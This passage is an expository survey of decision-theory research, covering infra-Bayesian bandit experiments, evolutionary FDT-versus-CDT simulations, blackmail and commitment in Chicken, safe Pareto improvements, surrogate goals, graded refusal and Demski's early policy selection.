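But the agent did not learn any of this. Its model already contained the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and Aryal and colleagues state that it had nothing left to learn. The experiment shows that the program calculates the best policy correctly when it has full information, but not that an agent could discover a predictor by experience, which is where Bell and colleagues found the difficulty. The pessimism of infra-Bayesianism probably has little effect here, since nothing about the problem is uncertain. The agent takes one box because it treats the prediction as depending on its policy, as other forms of policy selection do.

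Pessimism matters more in a second experiment, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms of a gambling machine. The first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Someone may be choosing these probabilities anew in each round, perhaps to trick the agent. The agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees it at least 0.4 per round on average, and it wouldn't switch even if the first arm had paid better many times. An opponent therefore can't lure it to the first arm and then lower the odds. If there is no opponent, the agent may earn up to 0.3 less per round on average than it would from the first arm.

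Aryal and colleagues measure a similar shortfall when the higher-reward arm may carry a rare, hidden loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds contained this trap, an ordinary Bayesian agent that had expected it in only 1% of them had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds contained it, the infra-Bayesian agent typically fell 39.6 short of the best possible policy, while a Bayesian agent with accurate expectations fell only 0.4 short. The experiment has no predictor, but it shows how much reward an agent can lose by guarding against a danger that is seldom present.

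### Selection among agents

A good policy can also spread through a population without any of its members learning, if those who follow it have more descendants. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulates this process for agents that follow FDT.

The main simulation has 10,000 agents, who meet in random pairs to play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 7 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. One third of the agents always defect (as CDT recommends), one third always cooperate, and one third follow FDT. Before choosing, each player receives a signal of the other's type, which is right 90% of the time.

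An FDT agent cooperates if the signal indicates another FDT agent, because the two probably reason alike. Otherwise it defects, even against an agent that always cooperates. In the first generation, FDT agents earn 6.8 on average, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. After every 100 pairings, 1% of the population reproduces and 1% dies, with high earners more likely to reproduce and low earners more likely to die. Another 0.1% change to a random type. FDT agents eventually take over the population.

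The outcome depends heavily on the signal's accuracy. When the signal is right at most 60% of the time, FDT agents never find cooperation worthwhile, so they defect and do no better than CDT agents. They start to win at about 65%. They also benefit from Topper's signal being equally accurate about every type. An agent that looked like an FDT agent but always defected would earn 9.4 on average against FDT agents, who earn only 6.7 against one another. Such impostors would spread until the signal was no longer worth trusting. A real population would need some way to keep them out, such as signs of character that are hard to fake.

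Topper also started a population with about nine CDT agents for every FDT agent. FDT still won after many generations, and he concludes that a CDT population is open to invasion. But when he turned off mutation, which randomly changes an agent's type, the ratio stayed at about nine to one. While FDT agents are rare, mutation adds to their number however well they perform. According to Topper, they began to cooperate with each other only when the two groups were about equal in size. Their early growth therefore seems to come more from mutation than from any advantage of their theory.

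In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, FDT agents can outcompete CDT agents without meeting one another. Topper put 1,500 agents of each type before a predictor who was right 99% of the time, with prizes of 1,000 and 10,000. On average, an FDT agent earns 9,910 a round and a CDT agent 1,100, so the CDT agents soon disappeared. He then ran six simulations with random prizes and a random accuracy above one half. FDT took over in three of them, with predictor accuracy as low as 68.9%. At that accuracy, leaving the smaller prize behind is worthwhile if the larger one is at least 1.82 times as big. Otherwise, FDT agents also take both boxes and have no advantage.

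These simulations show which policies spread when observers can read an agent's type and its descendants inherit that type. Schwarz could accept all of Topper's results because he doesn't judge rational choice by average success. Selection could also produce Schwarz's proud or caring CDT agents. Topper suggests that people may have evolved to be trustworthy because others can partly see their intentions, as poker players know.

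### When there is no later encounter

The store can treat fighting in an early town as an investment. Fighting costs 2 and brings in 3 for each later firm it keeps out, so it pays if it keeps out more than two thirds of a firm on average. The stock-trading agent can make a similar calculation if it expects more blackmailers. Refusing costs the agent an extra $50 million now and saves $100 million for each later demand it prevents, so it needs to prevent only half a demand on average. The woman with the $1 letter would have to prevent about a million similar letters.

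In the last town, fighting can't bring the store any later benefit, so even in the reputation models an ordinary store shares there, as in Selten's analysis. A policy of fighting can still be better if the firm can predict what the store would do. When a firm enters, the store loses 3 if it shares and 5 if it fights. By the same condition as for refusing blackmail, fighting is the better policy if firms enter less than three fifths as often when the store would fight as when it would share. This benefit comes from the firm's forecast, so if the firm enters anyway, fighting costs the store 2 more than sharing and gains it nothing.

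Topper calls this benefit an instant form of reputation. In standard game theory, he says, an act can affect only an agent's future reputation, but if others can partly read the agent, its planned act affects its reputation now. A causal decision theorist can agree that the plan has this benefit. But the driver makes up his mind before they reach the cash machine, so the hitchhiker can't justify paying him in the way the store can justify fighting in the first town.

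Few people have ever been certain that an encounter was their last of its kind, and this may affect how people judge these cases. Suppose the hitchhiker might need another rescue, and the next driver will know whether she paid the first one and will leave her behind if she didn't. With the same stakes as before, paying $1,000 now is worthwhile if the chance that she will need another rescue is more than about one in a thousand. Someone who feels sure that she should pay may be responding to a risk of that size, even though the story rules it out.

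The two reasons for taking a loss lead to different choices when the act is secret. If no other firm will ever hear how a store treated an entrant, a store that fights only for its reputation should share the market, but one that relies on being predictable still has to fight, because a firm that foresaw the secret exception would have entered to take advantage of it.

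## When refusing does not stop the threat

Refusing is the better policy only if people who refuse receive fewer threats than people who pay. Suppose the researcher never reads any source code and releases the virus against every rich agent he can find. Then *f* equals *t*, and an agent that refuses loses $150 million while one that pays loses $100 million. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend paying him, because his decision to release the virus doesn't depend on what the agent would do.

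### Threateners who ignore forecasts

Other blackmailers have a reason to imitate this researcher. If agents pay anyone who seems indifferent to their policy, a blackmailer who would otherwise have read their code and spared the ones that would refuse him can instead build a machine that threatens everybody.

Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game* (2016) discusses a similar problem in the game of that name, where a proposer suggests how to divide $10 and a responder either accepts or leaves them both with nothing. Suppose the responder is a robot programmed to reject any offer below $9. Offering $9 leaves the proposer with $1 instead of nothing. But if proposers always offered $9, anyone could turn himself into such a robot and collect it too. Yudkowsky therefore thinks the proposer should offer the $9 at most 55% of the time if he believes that somebody designed the robot. The proposer wouldn't reject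 a field's harvest as unfair, because nobody designed the field to exploit him.

Whether refusing would stop a threat depends on what would have happened if nobody ever gave in. The field would yield the same grain, but nobody would have built the robot. A bank that threatens to repossess a house would also still do so, because repossession recovers its money even if the threat never persuades a borrower to pay.

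The agent can look for evidence that refusing would not stop the threat. A blackmailer who has already lost $150 million on each of several people who refused is probably not just pretending to be undeterred, because few imitators could afford those losses. Other signs are easier to fake. For example, a company can send an employee who has no authority to negotiate. He truly can't respond to what the customer would do, but the company may have considered how customers usually react before sending him, so the customer should ask who benefits if she gives in.

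People seem to treat these cases differently. *Ultimatum Game* cites an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) in which responders were far more likely to accept $2 if the rules prevented the proposer from offering more. Yudkowsky thinks the responders were acting like agents who know that others are reasoning about them. But they may have resented a proposer who chose to be stingy, which would produce the same result.

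Suppose the stock-trading agent can't tell the two sorts of blackmailer apart. Let *g* be its chance of meeting one who would release the virus whatever agents did, and *m* the additional chance of meeting an imitator if its policy is to pay. Paying costs $100 million × (*g* + *m*) on average, and refusing costs $150 million × *g*, so refusing is better if *m* is more than half of *g*. For example, if *g* is 2% and *m* is 3%, paying costs $5 million and refusing costs $3 million. If *m* is less than half of *g*, paying is cheaper even though it rewards imitators. For the $1 letter, refusing would be better only if there were more than 999,999 imitators for every genuine case.

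### Chicken when both drivers can commit

A threatener may bind himself before he knows how his victim will respond, and she may bind herself to refuse without knowing what he has done. The standard model of this is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can dare (drive on) or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs:

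| | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| First driver dares | −9 each | First gets 5, second gets 1 |
| First driver swerves | First gets 1, second gets 5 | 3 each |

If a driver thinks the other driver will dare with probability *p*, his expected payoff is 5 − 14*p* from daring and 3 − 2*p* from swerving, so he should dare if *p* is below 1/6.

If he visibly throws out his steering wheel before she has decided, she will swerve, because she prefers 1 to −9, and he gets 5. But she would like to do the same to him. Suppose each has to decide whether to throw out the wheel without knowing whether the other has. If only one does, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both do, they get −9 each, and if neither does, they can both swerve and get 3 each. These are the payoffs in the table above, so being able to commit only moves the game of Chicken earlier.

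The drivers can crash without either of them miscalculating. If each sees a 10% chance that the other has committed, committing is worth 3.6 and waiting is worth 2.8, so both commit. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), makes the same point about conflict in general. Even if both sides would regret a fight afterwards, they may not avoid it, because each may think beforehand that the risk is worth taking.

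Policy selection doesn't obviously help here. An agent who chooses a policy assuming that the other side will foresee it and adapt is reasoning as if she moved first. In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992), Gibbard points out that if both drivers in a game of Chicken reason this way, they die in a head-on crash. He says they confuse two conditionals. A driver who trusts the other's foresight can accept that if he *is* going to drive straight, she expects it. It doesn't follow that if he *were* to drive straight, she would have expected it and swerved.

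Gibbard compares the driver to a man who is slow but reliable at arithmetic and has won prizes of $58 and $67, which he can collect only if he marks the correct total on a test. If he is going to mark $130, then $130 is the right answer, because he doesn't make mistakes. But he would be foolish to mark $130 instead of $125 because he wants the extra $5. Defenders of FDT can answer that a forecast depends on the agent's decision in a way that a sum doesn't. However, the other driver is choosing a policy as well as forecasting, and nothing in the game determines which of them should adapt.

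Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, extends this worry to all agents that choose purely by expected consequences. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats however those threats arose. Each therefore wants to commit first, where being first depends on who has learned of whose commitment rather than on clock time. Such agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner, when it knows less.

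In his main example, two artificial agents resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One treats a demand as bullying if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Many years later the two agents meet and go to war.

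Suppose Alice and Bob can divide $10 if they agree, and Bob has no use for more than $6. The Nash solution gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alice $6.25 and Bob $3.75, so each gets 62.5% of the most they could use. If Alice will accept nothing below $6.25 and Bob nothing below $5, they get nothing, although neither is trying to exploit the other.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents might not see this coming, because the pressure to commit affects them before they have had time to think it through. He also isn't reassured that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people, since a program may be able to bind itself just by altering its code. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how that would have gone if she could have committed herself to it. He isn't certain, though,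 that commitment races are a big problem.

### Making the crash less costly

The drivers could toss a coin to decide who dares, which would give each 3 on average. But a driver who expects to get 5 anyway has no reason to agree, and if both expect this, no outcome would satisfy both. Someone choosing on their behalf faces a similar problem. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers an outsider who can either let two people play Chicken or give them $5 each, and notes that the better choice depends on how they would have played.

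Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this question with what they call a *safe Pareto improvement*. This is a change to the game that makes nobody worse off and can make somebody better off, however the players would have played the original. Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct one for a version of Chicken in which the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and her 0. She would never choose this by herself, because swerving always gives her more. The drivers now agree to play on paper first. Each writes down "dare" or "swerve", and they bind themselves to act on the result as follows:

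| What they write | What they then do | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first "dare" | Second concedes, first pays her 3 | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second "dare" | Second concedes, first pays her 5 | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both "swerve" | Second concedes, first pays her 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

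Each new payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so a driver should still write "dare" only if the chance that the other will do so is below 1/6. If each would have dared one time in six in the original game, their average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83. They deliberately keep some risk of a real crash, because if writing "dare" were safe, both would write it, and a driver who would have won the original game could end up with less.

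This works only if people play the new game as they would have played the old one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explicitly assumes this for games that have the same structure and no dominated options. The assumption is reasonable for people who maximise expected utility, but Chicken has several equilibria, and they may not settle on the same one both times. They also have to agree before either has thrown out the steering wheel. In experiments on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that allowing payments between the players makes such improvements substantially more common, and larger, than earlier methods did.

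A potential victim can try something similar without the threatener's agreement, by adopting a *surrogate goal*. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year. For instance, the stock-trading agent might respond to threats against a worthless painting as it would to the threat of losing $150 million. A blackmailer could then threaten the painting instead of the market, and if the agent refused, the blackmailer would destroy only the painting.

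However, the agent needs a surrogate that is only slightly cheaper for the researcher to attack than the original target. He needed a 60% chance of payment because releasing the virus would cost him $150 million. If burning a painting costs him nothing, any chance of payment makes the threat worthwhile, so the agent may receive many more threats.

### Conditional commitments

A driver can also commit conditionally. She swerves if the other driver has committed to dare unconditionally, tosses a coin to decide who dares if he has made the same conditional commitment as hers, and dares otherwise. Two drivers with this commitment average 3 each and never crash. Against an unconditional darer, she gets 1 and he gets 5. Two unconditional darers get −9 each. Choosing between the two commitments is therefore another game of Chicken.

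DiGiovanni draws a similar conclusion about conditional commitments in general, including those that come from policy selection. Such commitments can stop an agent from overlooking obvious contingencies, but each side still has an incentive to make its decisions depend less on the other's. He expects intelligent agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but he thinks the usual arguments for this are weak.

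*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses conditions to limit the damage after demands clash. Each player submits a program that can respond to the other's program. If the original instructions would lead to a wasteful outcome and both programs allow renegotiation, the programs move to an outcome that is better for both players. Alice's and Bob's programs might give each player what the other's demand left over, so Alice would get $5 and Bob would get $3.75.

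But with this fallback, Alice loses nothing by demanding $9. She still gets the $5 that Bob's demand left her, while he gets only $1. So Bob has reason to accept renegotiation only if he trusts Alice to make the same demand she would have made without it.

### Graded refusal

Yudkowsky proposed a response between giving in and refusing outright in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). He would accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have done under a fair one. Suppose two players would get 12 each by cooperating throughout a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and 8 each by always defecting. Yudkowsky would reject 9 for himself and 14 for the other player, but could accept 10 for himself and 11 for the other, because the other player would then get less than 12 and gain nothing by insisting on a different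 idea of fairness.

*Ultimatum Game* uses this principle to set the probability of accepting an unfair offer. Suppose the responder thinks that $5 each is fair, and the proposer offers her $3 and keeps $7. If she accepts with probability 5/7, he gets $7 × 5/7 = $5 on average, the same amount he would get for certain by offering her $5. If she accepts slightly less often, he does worse on average than if he had offered $5. She therefore accepts any offer of *x* dollars below 5 with a probability just under 5/(10 − *x*). The last two columns of the table use acceptance rates that *Ultimatum Game* reports from an experiment.

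| Offer | Accept just under | Proposer's average, just under | Responder's average, just under | People who accepted | Proposer's average against them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 83.3% | $5 | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71.4% | $5 | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62.5% | $5 | $1.25 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55.6% | $5 | $0.56 | 20% | $1.80 |

The robot's 55% limit comes from the same calculation. If it gets $9 five times in nine and nothing otherwise, it averages $5.

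Graded refusal is locally costly. Once a responder has been offered $3, following this policy earns her 86 cents less on average than accepting would, though $2.14 more than always refusing. A proposer who always offers $3 loses much less than she does. If she accepts 70% of the time, he averages $4.90, only 10 cents less than he would get by being fair, while she averages $2.10 instead of $5. The policy removes his incentive to be greedy, but it hardly punishes him if he is greedy anyway.

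People in the experiment refused low offers far more often than was necessary to make those offers unprofitable. Yudkowsky suggests that this may make sense if some responders are soft. Suppose most people accept $3 with probability 70%, but a few accept it with probability 90%. Offering $3 becomes profitable once more than one responder in 14 is soft. If one in five were soft, the others would have to accept less than 66.8% of the time to keep the offer unprofitable.

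With graded refusal, Alice and Bob would waste about a fifth of the money instead of all of it. If Alice proposes to keep $6.25, Bob accepts with a probability just under 80%, so she averages about $5 and he averages about $3. In a comment on the 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful rule, in which each person gets what the other thinks is fair for them. Alice and Bob would then get the $5 and $3.75 of the renegotiation example. But another commenter objected that Alice's payoff then doesn't depend on what she assigns to Bob, so she could punish him on a whim. With graded refusal, she loses a little whenever she asks for more. Some waste may be unavoidable, since *Ultimatum Game* credits Armstrong with a proof that no bargaining solution can both avoid waste and give people no incentive to lie about their preferences.

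The method also applies to threats. An agent that pays the researcher slightly less than 60% of the time leaves an imitator with no profit. Against a blackmailer who cannot be deterred, it loses an average of about 0.6 × $100 million + 0.4 × $150 million = $120 million, compared with $150 million if it always refuses. This policy is better than always paying if imitators would be more than a fifth as common as genuine cases. Always refusing is better than always paying only if they would be more than half as common.

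In Chicken, a driver can swerve for a committed opponent with a probability just under 6/7. The opponent's expected payoff is then slightly less than the 3 he could have had by agreeing to toss a coin, but the drivers crash about one time in seven.

These odds deter only someone who knows and believes them, and the agent must know roughly how much the threatener would lose from a refusal. If he loses nothing by carrying out a threat, only a payment rate of zero deters him, so the woman with the $1 letter can't use this method to escape her dilemma. DiGiovanni thinks the existing proposals for handling incompatible demands are promising but still have problems with incentives and with making commitments credible.

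### An agent that out-thinks its predictor

Lewis and Richardson's point about the Predictor and the Avoider also applies to programs that can read each other's code. Gibbard notes that if one program is designed to match the other's move and the other is designed to avoid a match, at least one can't compute the other's move in time.

In a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent can do worse because it has more computing power than the predictor. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the agent can run the predictor's entire calculation and learn what is in the opaque box. The predictor can't simulate the agent in full, but it can still reason accurately about how the agent chooses. If the agent would take both boxes after working out the contents, the predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty. An agent without the power to run the calculation might have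 left with $1,000,000.

This resembles the version with transparent boxes, except that the agent learns the contents by thinking rather than looking. It could do the whole calculation before observing anything, so choosing a policy as if it had observed nothing isn't enough to protect it.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) proposes that an agent commit to a policy early in its reasoning. The agent uses a *logical inductor*, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. If the agent will eventually run the inductor for *n* steps, it first pauses after a much smaller number, such as the logarithm of *n*. It chooses a policy using its rough beliefs at that point, and the policy specifies how to act on everything it will work out later.

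At this early stage, the agent doesn't yet know what the predictor did, so it can still treat the prediction as depending on its policy. If the stage is early enough, the predictor can reproduce the agent's choice of policy and respond to it. The agent therefore does best to choose one-boxing, and it still one-boxes when it later learns that the box is full. If the predictor fills the box whenever the chance of one-boxing is at least 95%, the agent can take both boxes almost 5% of the time and gain nearly $50 extra on average.

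The same method makes the agent refuse in XOR Blackmail, since even an agent with crude beliefs can tell that paying doesn't make a disaster less likely. It can also make the agent pay in counterfactual mugging when the "coin" is a mathematical fact, such as whether a certain digit of π is even, but only if the agent chooses its policy before computing the digit. The agent can choose at a fairly late stage if the digit is the trillionth, but it may already have computed the tenth digit by almost any stage at which it has sensible beliefs.

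Demski admits that he has no principled way to choose the stage, and calls his method "just a dirty trick". An agent that chooses at a later stage may already know things it should have ignored, but at an earlier stage it takes stranger possibilities seriously. In the comments, Richard Ngo asked whether a still earlier stage could decide how to use the later ones. Martín Soto replied that extra levels might help in particular cases but couldn't remove the trade-off. Getting the timing right in general would require knowing in advance which information to use, which takes either a lot of thought or luck. Demski would rather look for a way to respect human intuitions about which facts to ignore.

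An earlier stage doesn't solve every problem either. In Troll Bridge, the agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge, but a troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, if and only if the agent crosses as one of its random experiments. Demski sketches an argument, which he says he hasn't checked in detail, that the agent will eventually prove that crossing brings 0 and from then on cross only in its experiments. Choosing a slower-growing *f* only delays this.

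Fixing a policy early is also a way of moving first. Kokotajlo compares it to making many commitments at once, and it brings the same danger. If an agent playing Chicken decides not to swerve before it has worked out what its opponent will do, nothing it learns later can make it back down. But if its opponent has done the same, they crash, even if a little more calculation would have shown either of them that the other wasn't going to swerve. Demski expects the outcome to change dramatically when two such agents fix their policies at different stages, but he doesn't claim to know how they would play.
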